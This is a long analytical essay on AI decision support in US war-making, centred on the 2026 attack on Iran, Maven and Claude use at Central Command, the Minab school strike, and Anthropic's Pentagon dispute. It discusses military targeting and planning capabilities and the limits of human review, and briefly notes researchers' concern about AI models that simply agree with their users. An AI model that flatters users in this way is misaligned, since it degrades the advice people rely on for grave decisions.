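Better planning software could also make forecasts of quick wars harder to defend. Stanley admitted at a conference in September that the Pentagon had underestimated how long wars would last. He said his job was shifting from targeting to supplies for "the 90-day fight, the 120-day fight, the 180-day fight". All three exceed the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit. If lawyers saw before the first strike that a supply model had interceptor missiles running out on day 70, they would find it harder to describe the operation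 as short.

### China and Israel

In October 2025, Reuters reported a claim by researchers at Xi'an Technological University that their system, built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The researchers estimated that human planners would need 48 hours. The speed is useful only if the scenarios are more than variations on one plan.

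The South China Morning Post reported in 2024 that researchers at China's National Defence University had built an AI commander to lead one side in large simulated wars. They kept it in the laboratory because the Communist Party insists on commanding the armed forces itself. China last fought a major war in 1979, so its officers have more reason than most to learn from simulations. China's legislature cannot realistically refuse its leaders a war, but AI could change the advice those leaders hear from their officers.

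Israel's best-known systems produce targets. Gospel recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender gives individuals a suspicion score. Aviv Kochavi, who led Israel's armed forces until January 2023, said that intelligence officers used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that AI had raised this to 100 a day. An air force with 50 targets runs out within days, so a government that knows it will not run out may be more willing to begin a long air campaign. The war that began in October 2023 doesn't show this effect, because Israel would have fought after Hamas's attack with or without the software.

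### The pace of the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers at Newcastle University, said strikes of that speed and scale would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI (Angelo, 2026, *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*).

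Armed forces could open a war on a large scale before they had such tools. On 21 March 2003, the first day of heavy bombing in Iraq, American and allied forces launched about 1,700 aircraft sorties and cruise missiles combined. Sorties are not the same as targets, but the comparison suggests that AI reduced the labour behind a large opening attack more than it made one possible. The later days are a better test, because planners can prepare the first day's target list months ahead, but staff then had to find new targets during the fighting. After the first day, American forces struck about 320 targets a day for more than five weeks.

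Most of the figures for time saved come from people who command the forces or run the programmes. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations, credited AI with getting warnings to aircrews much faster, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that Maven and Claude were "turning weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations".

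| Task | Before | With AI | Who makes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sifting operational data | Hours or days | Seconds | Admiral Cooper |
| Warning aircrews of threats | 20–30 minutes | 2–3 seconds | Lieutenant General Conley |
| Planning battles during the campaign | Weeks | "Real-time" | Unnamed sources |
| Staffing a fast targeting cell | More than 2,000 people | About 20 people | Assessment of army exercises, 2023–24 |

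None of these figures measures the time between a president's first request for options and his order to attack. Aircraft carriers and air-defence batteries take weeks to reach a distant region, so faster planning would bring a large war forward only if the forces were already in place. Central Command did use Claude in the lead-up to the attack to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026). The reports do not say what the simulations predicted or whether anyone outside the command saw them.

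Cooper said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. How much they can check depends on how many people there are. If the 20 people in the exercise each spent 12 hours on a list of 1,000 targets, they would have just over 14 minutes for each target. Working the same hours, the 2,000 people in the older cell would have had 24 hours for each. Nobody has published how many people reviewed targets in Iran, and they may have checked many of the first day's targets long before that day. Even so, witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions.

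### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Iran said at least 168 people had died, while a UN mission counted 157. Most of the dead were children. President Trump at first blamed Iran.

In September 2026 the American press reported on an internal Pentagon inquiry into the US attack on an Iranian primary school. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises the findings. The school building had once belonged to a military base, but satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Investigators also blamed overreliance on AI. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated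 or inconsistent information. Palantir said it was responsible neither for the underlying data nor for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

How much AI contributed is still in dispute. In March, officials told The New York Times that the mistake was human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry by then. The headline of Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), from a newsletter hostile to the administration, goes further than the findings the article describes, which also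 include old imagery, flawed intelligence and staff cuts.

These accounts are compatible if officers relied on Maven for a check it was not built to make. An old label in a database is a human error, and someone who opened a recent photograph could have caught it in well under 14 minutes. The reviewers would not have opened one if they thought Maven had already checked the label.

The same misunderstanding could affect a decision for war. Suppose a planning tool draws on a five-year-old judgement that an enemy's army will not fight. The planners may assume that the software checks how old its inputs are, while the supplier assumes that the planners do. The misunderstanding would be harder to discover in this case, because a photograph can show that a barracks has become a school but not that an army's morale has improved.

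### Smaller staffs and informal objections

Commanders say that AI improves their decisions as well as speeding them up. Cooper said it let leaders "cut through the noise". Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software does the collecting, the people who remain can do more analysing.

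Cukor's figures can be combined with those from the exercise, though they describe different groups. If 2,000 people spend 3% of their time on analysis, they do as much of it as 60 full-time analysts. A cell of 20 who never had to collect data would do only a third as much. To get more analysis done than before, the command would have to keep more than 60 of the 2,000, or the software would have to do some of the analysis well.

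A large staff can also catch mistakes that nobody has asked it to look for. Suppose each person who handles a plan has a one in a thousand chance of noticing a serious flaw and reporting it. With 2,000 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 86%. With 20 people it is 2%, and each would need to be about a hundred times as likely to notice and report the flaw to match the larger staff. This assumes that everybody sees enough of the plan to recognise the flaw. In practice most of a large staff sees only fragments of it, so cutting the staff would reduce the chance of catching the flaw by less than this.

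Most of the 2,000 were never a check on going to war, because they chose and processed targets and had no say in whether to fight. Russia's invasion of Ukraine needed an enormous army, but the units learned of it too late to object. A large staff does make secrecy difficult, though. When preparing an attack takes thousands of people, some may alert a legislator, an ally or a journalist, and leaders have to plan for that. A leader who needs only a few dozen people could keep the plan secret for longer, which would protect soldiers from a leak but give opponents of the attack less time to object.

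The Pentagon still has far more than a few dozen people, however. The number of people with access to Maven doubled in eight months, and a logistics officer who can see the munitions data may notice a problem that once stayed in another department's files. A scholar and former intelligence officer writing for Georgia Tech argues that using AI in war depends on extensive infrastructure and skilled people. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, in her analysis for The Washington Institute, accepts that speed has advantages but insists that analysts must know when to question the machine. The army has compared how many people a targeting cell needs with and without Maven. In exercises, it could also test whether analysts know when to question the machine by planting a flaw in the plan and counting how often each cell reports it.

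### Anthropic's terms as a check

A supplier's limits on its model may not restrain a government, which can stop using the product. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon restricted the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company drop these limits and allow any lawful use, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which requires military contractors to remove Claude from their work for the Pentagon.

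Neither of Anthropic's limits concerned the decision to go to war. The Soufan Center notes that using Claude to prepare the attack on Iran did not necessarily breach them, and the same is true of Claude's reported use in the raid that captured Maduro. Even if the Pentagon had accepted every term, its staff could have asked Claude to simulate a war and draft the case for it.

The company's refusal did not delay the war either. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, reported that Central Command was using Claude within hours of the president's ban, because the model was so deeply built into Pentagon systems that removing it would take months. That dependence gave Anthropic some leverage, but only temporarily. By 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, and Maven had switched months earlier. Emil Michael, the department's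 technology chief, said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and that relying on a single model was a mistake. A government that can choose between several suppliers has little reason to accept one company's conditions.

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument for its position. Voters can remove a president but not a company's directors, and a supplier that could switch off a planning tool during a crisis would have power without being accountable to the public. But under "any lawful use", the government's own lawyers largely decide what is lawful. For a decision to go to war, that means the Office of Legal Counsel, which approved the Maduro raid. A supplier that accepts the phrase therefore adds no check beyond the government's internal one.

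The courts have not given suppliers much protection. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless". On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A supplier needs some such ability to enforce any limit by technical means, so on this reasoning the Pentagon could exclude a supplier for being able to act as a check. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

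## The decision to attack Iran in 2026: a case report

American forces already had Maven and Claude when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. We can therefore check the decision for each suspected harm of AI decision support: too little time, too much optimism and too few people with a say.

The published documents show when the war began, what legal grounds the president gave and how members of Congress voted, but contain almost nothing about the meetings in which he decided. Most of what is known about those meetings comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. The fullest account is *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns*, a New York Times article carried by The Irish Times. It is based on interviews for a book, and the White House declined to comment. Many officials spoke after the war had started to go badly, when anyone who had warned against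 it had a reason to say so.

Named and unnamed officials agree that the administration foresaw that Iran might try to close the Strait of Hormuz. About a fifth of the world's oil passes through the strait, which lies on Iran's southern coast. Two weeks into the war, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that the administration had planned for Iran closing the strait, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima. Her colleague Olivia Wales later said that President Trump knew Iran would try to close it, as reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump*.

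### From the presentation to the order

On 11 February Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented Trump and a few advisers with the case for a joint attack in the White House Situation Room. According to the New York Times, the Israelis said that bombing could destroy Iran's missile programme in a few weeks. They thought Iran's government would be too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz and unlikely to do much harm to American interests in neighbouring countries. Israel's intelligence service, Mossad, expected street protests to resume and perhaps bring the government down. "Sounds good to me," Trump told Netanyahu.

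American intelligence analysts examined the plan overnight and divided it into four aims. The first was to kill the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and the second was to cripple Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours. The others were a popular uprising and a new, secular government. On 12 February two senior intelligence officials told Trump's advisers that the United States could achieve the first two aims, but that the other two were detached from reality. When Trump joined the meeting, the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, called the Israeli scenarios for regime change "farcical". General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the Israelis routinely oversold their plans. Trump replied that regime change would be "their problem" and remained interested in the first two aims.

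Caine also warned that a major campaign would badly deplete American munitions, including interceptor missiles, and that the strait would be very hard to secure. He never told Trump not to attack. Vice President JD Vance came closest, telling Trump in front of colleagues that a war could cause regional chaos and untold casualties and break up the president's political coalition. Once a large campaign seemed certain, Vance argued for overwhelming force, hoping to end the war quickly.

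The third warning came from Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. According to Ynet's summary of an August report in The Wall Street Journal, Trump called her to the Oval Office days before the attack and asked whether it was the right move. She said that killing Khamenei could produce a harder-line government that was more willing to pursue nuclear weapons. She also expected Iran to close the strait and strike American forces. Military leaders warned of American casualties. Trump told his team that Iran would probably give in before closing the strait, and that the armed forces could handle a closure if it happened. He said the war would be over within six weeks.

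In the last days of February, the Americans and Israelis discussed new intelligence that Khamenei would meet other leaders above ground in daylight, and Netanyahu urged Trump to move fast. That week Trump's envoys, Jared Kushner and Steve Witkoff, reported from talks in Geneva that they could probably negotiate something with Iran, but that it would take months.

The final meeting began at about 5 pm on 26 February and lasted about an hour and a half. Vance told Trump that he thought the war was a bad idea but would support it. Caine described the risks and gave no opinion. The White House counsel, David Warrington, said the plan, as officials had presented it, was legally permissible. Caine told Trump he had until 4 pm the next day to decide. Trump's order, which ended with "No aborts. Good luck," came 22 minutes before that deadline.

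### What the administration told Congress

On 24 February Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Ratcliffe briefed the Gang of Eight, the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. The briefing lasted an hour, according to Michigan Public (2026). Afterwards the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, said the administration had to "make its case to the American people", quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Schumer says Trump administration must ‘make its case’ after Rubio briefing* (2026). Hvylya, summarising another New York Times report, writes that Rubio discussed the intelligence, the possible timing and a way for Iran to avoid an attack. He did not say that the aims now included removing Iran's leadership.

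Rubio called the Gang of Eight again on the night of 27 February and reached seven of them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* (2026). If the New York Times is right about the timing, Trump had sent the order that afternoon, so Rubio was telling them about a decision already made. The Armed Services Committees heard only after the strikes had begun. The briefing on 24 February was therefore the only contact that could count as the consultation the War Powers Resolution requires, and it reached eight of the 535 members of Congress.

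Congress could have voted on whether to attack Iran without learning when the attack would come. The administration had good reason to hide the date and what it knew about Khamenei's meeting, but the general question of whether to attack was already public. *War powers debate intensifies after Trump orders attack on Iran* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that members of both chambers had drafted resolutions on that question long before the strikes. It contrasts Trump's approach with that of George W. Bush, who spent months seeking authorisation before invading Iraq in 2003.

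In his 48-hour report of 2 March, Trump did not give the required estimate of the fighting (White House, 2026). He wrote that nobody could yet know "the full scope and duration" of the operations. This was probably true, but it is hard to reconcile with the nature, scope and duration test, which depends on such a forecast. The Senate Republican Leader (2026) defended the operation by saying that it involved no ground troops and resembled those of earlier presidents. His office quoted John Kerry, a Democrat, who in June 2011, during the Libya campaign, had defended presidents' use of force without a vote.

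The State Department published its fullest legal justification on 21 April, almost two months after the attack. The department said the United States had acted partly at Israel's request, according to Jewish Insider's *Trump administration memo details legal case for Iran war, cites Israeli request* (2026). Trump's report of 2 March had mentioned defending Israel but not an Israeli request.

### The 60-day limit and the votes

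A ceasefire took effect on 8 April, though Trump dated his order 7 April. The 60-day limit, counted from his report of 2 March, ran out on 1 May. On 30 April Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that the clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire". The next day Trump declared in a letter to Congress that the hostilities "have terminated" (White House, 2026).

Trump had used 36 of the 60 days by 7 April. If the clock only paused then, he would have had 24 days left when fighting resumed. If the hostilities had ended instead, any new fighting would start a new 60-day period. That would let a president fight for 59 days, declare a ceasefire and begin again, as often as he liked.

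The facts did not fit either claim well. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Kelly (2026) on 7 June, 38 Democratic senators pointed out that more than 15,000 troops were still deployed and the navy was blockading Iran's ports. They noted that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had acknowledged in May that the blockade meant an armed conflict still existed. They also asked for any Office of Legal Counsel opinion that justified the war. Three days later, *Iran Fighting Intensifies With Congress Divided on War Power Questions* (Caldwell, 2026) described both sides exchanging fire.

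Tess Bridgeman, a former National Security Council lawyer, saw an unusual concession in Trump's letter of 1 May. The letter gave the date "hostilities" began, while presidents usually avoid admitting that they have begun at all. She argues in Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* that a court could rely on this concession without having to define "hostilities".

Congress voted on the war repeatedly. The House had taken up a resolution in early March, but no measure passed both chambers until June.

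| Date | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Senate, to bring a joint resolution out of committee | Passed |
| By late May | House, on a concurrent resolution | Failed on a tie |
| 23 June | Senate, on a concurrent resolution already passed by the House | Passed |
| 23 July | Senate | Failed, 47–49 |
| 24 September | Senate | Failed, 49–50 |
| 19 November | Senate | Failed, 48–51 |

The June resolution directed Trump to withdraw American forces from the hostilities. The White House dismissed it, and Trump resumed bombing in July. Just Security's lawyers infer that the administration was treating the new strikes as a separate war with its own 60 days. Even on that theory, the second 60 days would have run out around mid-September. The lawyers consider the resolution legally important whether or not it binds the president. Under Justice Robert Jackson's framework from a 1952 Supreme Court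 case, a president who acts against the expressed will of Congress has the weakest claim to authority. *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* (Hurowitz, 2026) reports that in September, after another failed Senate vote, the advocacy group NIAC Action asked a court to declare the war unconstitutional.

The timing may help explain why the June measure passed. Six days earlier, the United States and Iran had reached an interim agreement to reopen the strait and begin 60 days of nuclear talks, so Republicans who voted for the measure were not obviously abandoning troops in battle. Iran then resumed attacks on ships, and the later votes took place after the agreement broke down.

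CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* reports that four Republicans voted to advance the resolution in September. The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers* reports that only three did on 19 November, although Republicans had just lost the midterm elections heavily. One Democrat, John Fetterman, voted against it both times. By November, senators had been watching the war for almost nine months, so haste cannot explain that result. Loyalty to the president explains more of it, though some Republicans may also have thought withdrawing would reward Iran.

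Public opinion and foreign governments seem to have restrained Trump more than Congress did. The Wall Street Journal reported that when friends asked why he had accepted the June agreement, he cited White House polling in which nearly 80% of Americans wanted a deal on any terms. In late July he ordered a huge assault, then pulled back after leaders in the region urged him not to escalate. This supports Waxman's view that politics can restrain a president where the law does not, but here political pressure did so only after the war had begun.

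### Was there too little time?

Seventeen days passed between Netanyahu's presentation and the attack. Kennedy announced his blockade of Cuba six days after learning of the missiles. Trump's advisers therefore had more time than Kennedy's, but they seem to have made less use of it. Several told The New York Times that Trump had effectively made up his mind weeks before the attack and only had to choose the date. The continuing talks with Iran gave the armed forces extra time to move ships and aircraft into place.

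There was also a concrete reason to wait. Vance argued that sanctions were already crippling Iran's economy and that it might agree to dismantle its nuclear programme. If the talks failed, Trump would have a stronger case for an attack. Kushner and Witkoff's estimate suggests that this option needed several months.

The new intelligence about Khamenei shortened the schedule at the end. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* attributes the two countries' knowledge of Iran to years of work with human and technical sources. Software may have helped to sort that material. It could in principle also have created the deadline, by finding a target that would soon disappear, but none of the accounts reports that it did.

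Fast analysis may even have helped the internal check. The analysts needed only one night to separate the parts of Netanyahu's plan they considered achievable from those they considered fantasy, and the president heard their conclusions the next day. If they used AI for any of this, it helped them object sooner.

The White House kept military planners out of the prewar discussions and then suddenly required them to reposition forces, according to a CNN report summarised by Ynet. More worryingly, software may have contributed to their exclusion, because a leader who knows that planners can use it to catch up quickly has less reason to involve them early. There is no evidence that anyone in the White House reasoned this way.

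### Where the optimism came from

Some of the forecasts Trump heard were much better than others.

| Forecast before the war | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Iran would be too weak to close the strait | Israeli officials | Iran blocked most shipping within days |
| Protests could help bring down the government | Mossad | Khamenei's son succeeded him, and the government survived |
| The United States could cripple Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours | US intelligence officials | Iran struck countries across the region and kept attacking ships |
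| Hardliners might replace Khamenei | CIA and Gabbard | They did |
| A long campaign would deplete munitions | Caine | Stockpiles came under strain |

American intelligence officials considered the second of Netanyahu's aims achievable, which seems to have been too optimistic. Rubio told the final meeting that the United States could destroy Iran's missile programme, but weeks into the campaign RUSI cited reported American assessments that Iran could still field up to 70% of its prewar mobile launchers. The analysts may have meant that the aim was achievable with more time or more force, and their written assessment is still secret. A command would use software for this kind of forecast, since it depends on counting launchers, aircraft and bombs. If AI made anyone too optimistic, it was more likely about this aim than about the uprising, which Trump's own officials ridiculed.

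The published accounts give other reasons for Trump's confidence. Iran had barely retaliated after American forces bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and it had left the strait open. In January 2026 commandos had captured Nicolás Maduro without losing anyone. RUSI and The New York Times connect that raid to Trump's expectations for Iran. Trump answered "Because it always is" when the commentator Tucker Carlson asked how he knew that the war would go well.

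Some officials also relied on the plausible argument that closing the strait would be "economic suicide" for Iran, because it would block Iran's own oil exports. American planners expected Iran to lay so many mines that no tanker could pass. Iran instead relied mainly on missiles and drones, which could threaten other countries' ships without stopping its own. This let it keep exporting oil until Trump imposed a blockade in April. Human wargames had predicted the closure for years, and Dennis Ross, a former Obama official, said that they began with the strait "every single time".

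In the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, Tufts University professor Alex de Waal describes testing what a language model might have advised. He asked Claude to write a memo to the president about joining Israel in the attack, using only public material from 26 February or earlier. Claude wrote it in about four minutes. It predicted that Iran would close the strait without waiting to see how the fighting went. It gave rapid political collapse a 10–15% chance, a prolonged regional war 40–50%, and a stalemate under hardliners 35–45%.

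De Waal ran this test after the war had begun, and he asked the model specifically about the risks of retaliation. He checked the dates of the sources, but the model may still have known of later events. A user who asked for the fastest route to victory might have received a more optimistic memo. Still, the result is evidence against the claim that a model would necessarily have encouraged the war. It also suggests a limit to what AI advice could have achieved, since Trump had already heard similar warnings from his general, his vice president and his intelligence chief.

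### Who was left out, and why

The administration involved few people in the decision. Most cabinet secretaries did not know about the meeting on 11 February. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who would have to deal with an oil crisis, did not attend the final meeting, and neither did Gabbard. Some diplomats responsible for the Middle East learned of the attack from social media. The State Department did not urge Americans to leave the region until after the war began. By then, commercial airspace had closed, stranding tens of thousands of people. Officials from these departments would probably have raised these problems, though they might not have stopped the war.

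Administration officials told The Wall Street Journal that they had deliberately kept the group small to prevent leaks and let Trump respond quickly. Trump had handled the June 2025 strikes similarly. He had also cut the staff of the National Security Council, which normally collects the departments' views and tests options before they reach the president. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) treats the war as a prime example of a president acting without that process. Small Wars Journal (2026) found no public evidence that officials had answered, or even seriously asked, basic strategic questions before the attack.

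None of these accounts describes Trump replacing an adviser with an AI model. His sceptical advisers were in the room. Vance attended the final meeting and said what he thought. Caine kept asking "And then what?", according to The New York Times, but Trump tended to hear only what he wanted. Steven Cheung, the communications director, pointed out that voters had not chosen more wars, then told Trump that whatever he decided would be right. Researchers worry about AI models that agree with their users, but people were already agreeing with the president in this way.

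Important intelligence assessments did reach Trump, if the accounts of Ratcliffe's briefing and Gabbard's visit are accurate. In a Foreign Policy essay that appeared in Turkish as *Bir otopsi*, Ariane Tabatabai and Julia Curlee write that intelligence assessments did not reach him. They also argue that he weakened the National Security Council, purged military leaders and politicised intelligence. That damage to the process may have mattered more after the warnings were delivered, because no staff had the job of making the president respond to them.

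### Claude at Central Command

The best evidence that AI was used in the preparations comes from The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026), which reports that Central Command used Claude to simulate battles. Central Command declined to comment on specific systems, and no published account reports that any output from the simulations reached the president.

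Claude could plausibly have influenced the decision through the briefings Trump received. Cooper, whose command reportedly ran the simulations, repeatedly briefed him before the war, together with Hegseth and Caine. Their presentations described "decisive" options for striking missile launchers, radars, weapons factories and warships, and officials said the presentations carried more weight with Trump than Vance's case for talks. At the final meeting, Hegseth estimated how long the campaign would take with a given force. Such an estimate could have come from a simulation, and officials could have presented it without telling Trump that Claude had helped produce it.

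But staffs also produced such estimates before the wars of 1991 and 2003. Even if Claude contributed a number to a slide, Claude would have made war more likely only if the number was more favourable than the staff's own estimate and Trump cared about the difference. He may not have cared if he had already decided weeks earlier.

### Striking speed and strategic success

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, makes the clearest argument that AI contributed to the failure. Quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), he says that targeting systems are built to generate as many valuable targets as possible and do not assess whether hitting more targets faster will win a war. He thinks leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when Iran did not collapse.

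The course of the war supports part of this. American forces struck targets at the rate that Maven made possible, and by July Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the target list was "mostly exhausted", but Iran was still attacking ships. The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump kept asking aides why Iran had not surrendered despite the bombing, which suggests he may have confused destruction with victory.

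But most of this happened after the decision to attack. The most relevant evidence from before the war concerns Caine. He would warn about one part of the operation, then mention that the United States had an almost unlimited supply of cheap precision bombs and could strike Iran for weeks. Trump seemed to think the second point cancelled the first. This is the confusion Feldstein describes, but it came from the number of bombs and the prospect of controlling the air. AI does not appear in the story.

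Earlier leaders made the same mistake without AI. O'Connor compares Cooper's exhausted target list to remarks by Curtis LeMay about Korea and Donald Rumsfeld about Afghanistan. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, presents Iran as another failure of strategic air power, "even AI-aided". On this view, AI let the armed forces carry out an old, unreliable strategy faster. A faster campaign can still strengthen the belief that bombing will be enough, because each day's results look more impressive. Nobody has shown that this affected Trump before 28 February.

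AI may also have contributed to the decision indirectly, through the Maduro raid. American forces reportedly used Claude in that operation too, and the raid's success made Trump more confident. If Claude helped the raid succeed, it helped make war with Iran seem easy without producing any forecast about Iran. How much this mattered depends on whether the raid would have succeeded without Claude, and no public evidence settles that.

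The main rival explanation is that intelligence agencies warned Trump, but he preferred people who made the war sound easy. Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* calls this pattern "permission capture" and rejects the idea that the agencies failed. This explanation fits the reported meetings better than Feldstein's argument does. It explains why accurate warnings had so little effect without assuming any hidden AI output. Party loyalty helps explain why the Senate did not stop the war.

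The leadership explanation also has a weakness, because it can seem to account for any war that a president starts against advice, including one that goes well. If Iran's government had collapsed in March, people might now cite the same meetings as an example of bold leadership. A good process might not have prevented the war either. Lyndon Johnson heard a thorough case against escalation in Vietnam in 1965, and George W. Bush obtained a vote in Congress before invading Iraq, but both went ahead. It is easier to judge the process by whether the president had to answer the objections. In the reported meetings he mostly did not answer them, and nobody present could make him do so.

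The two explanations are compatible, because a president inclined to attack would find fast, impressive strike plans especially persuasive. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to know whether he would have attacked with a slower plan, with 100 targets on the first day instead of 1,000. He reportedly committed weeks before the final briefings, which suggests he might have, although he had already seen military plans by then.

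### How much the silence about AI shows

Journalists have described these meetings in detail without mentioning AI advice. Their silence is stronger evidence against AI having changed the president's mind than against AI output having appeared in his briefings. Suppose there was a 50% chance that AI output appeared somewhere in the briefings. People in the room might not know that software had produced a figure, so perhaps only one such case in five would be reported. The silence then lowers the probability to about 44%. Now suppose there was a 50% chance that an AI forecast changed the president's mind. Participants would probably remember that, so perhaps four such cases in five would be reported. The silence then lowers the probability to about 17%.

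These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to get because the setting is classified. But they show why the Iran record is better evidence against a decisive role for AI than against a minor one. The record also shows that a president can discard warnings, leave out departments and avoid a vote in Congress without any known help from AI. Because the checks were already so weak, this case is weak evidence of what AI would do to stronger ones. A forecast might affect an undecided leader who consults widely more than it affected Trump.

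Some of the missing evidence probably exists. Central Command may have kept its simulation runs, the Pentagon should have the slides that Cooper, Caine and Hegseth presented, and the intelligence agencies should have the assessment of 12 February. With these records, investigators could check whether any estimate on the slides came from Claude.

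## Rules and reforms: which weakness each would address

Before the attack on Iran, no American rule on military AI would have required officials to show Central Command's simulations to the president's lawyers or to Congress. The main rules govern weapons, and the pledges on nuclear arms cover only the order to fire.

### Weapons and nuclear launches

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the Pentagon last revised it in January 2023. It requires weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that this phrase has never had a clear definition. Weapons must also work as intended, stay within geographic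 limits and allow people to stop them. Senior officials review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

The directive doesn't apply to a language model that forecasts how long a war will last, because the model isn't a weapon. It also exempts cyber tools, including those that counter-attack automatically, which worried Deeks. A government could comply fully with the directive and still make decisions about war faster, with more optimistic forecasts and fewer advisers.

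A president can also have the directive rewritten. On 5 June 2026 Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, in a memorandum that also told officials to remove "unnecessary barriers" to deploying AI quickly (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgement. The memorandum also ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026), which gives suppliers even less chance of acting as a check than Anthropic had.

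In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should have that control. No inspectors verify these pledges, and software that can launch a missile looks much like software that can't. The pledges guarantee that at least one person decides, but not that this person has time to think or has to ask anyone else.

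They also don't guarantee that the person has evidence independent of the software. Suppose two warning systems each raise a false alarm on one night in a hundred. If they fail independently, both will do so on about one night in 10,000. If both use the same AI model to interpret their sensors, they could fail together as often as one night in a hundred. Either way, the president sees two systems agree. Stanislav Petrov could doubt the Soviet alarm in 1983 partly because it showed only five missiles, and he thought a real American attack would involve far more. A leader with ten minutes to decide and no separate knowledge has little basis for disagreeing with the warning systems.

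One remedy is to restrict what governments do with AI warnings. Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* includes advice from the political scientist Benjamin Zala, who would give priority to tasks such as working out how forces under attack could evade the attack. Moving a submarine after a false alarm does little harm, so a government can accept fast advice about evasion and demand better evidence before it shoots.

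### The 2027 defence bill

Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, proposed in May 2026, would make the Pentagon update its policies for AI systems that recommend, support or "materially influence" operational decisions about using force. It would cover systems for operational planning as well as targeting. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change".

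The new policies would have to cover approval, testing, training, ways for operators to override a system, and auditability. The Pentagon would report to Congress's defence committees twice a year until the end of 2032 on which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended.

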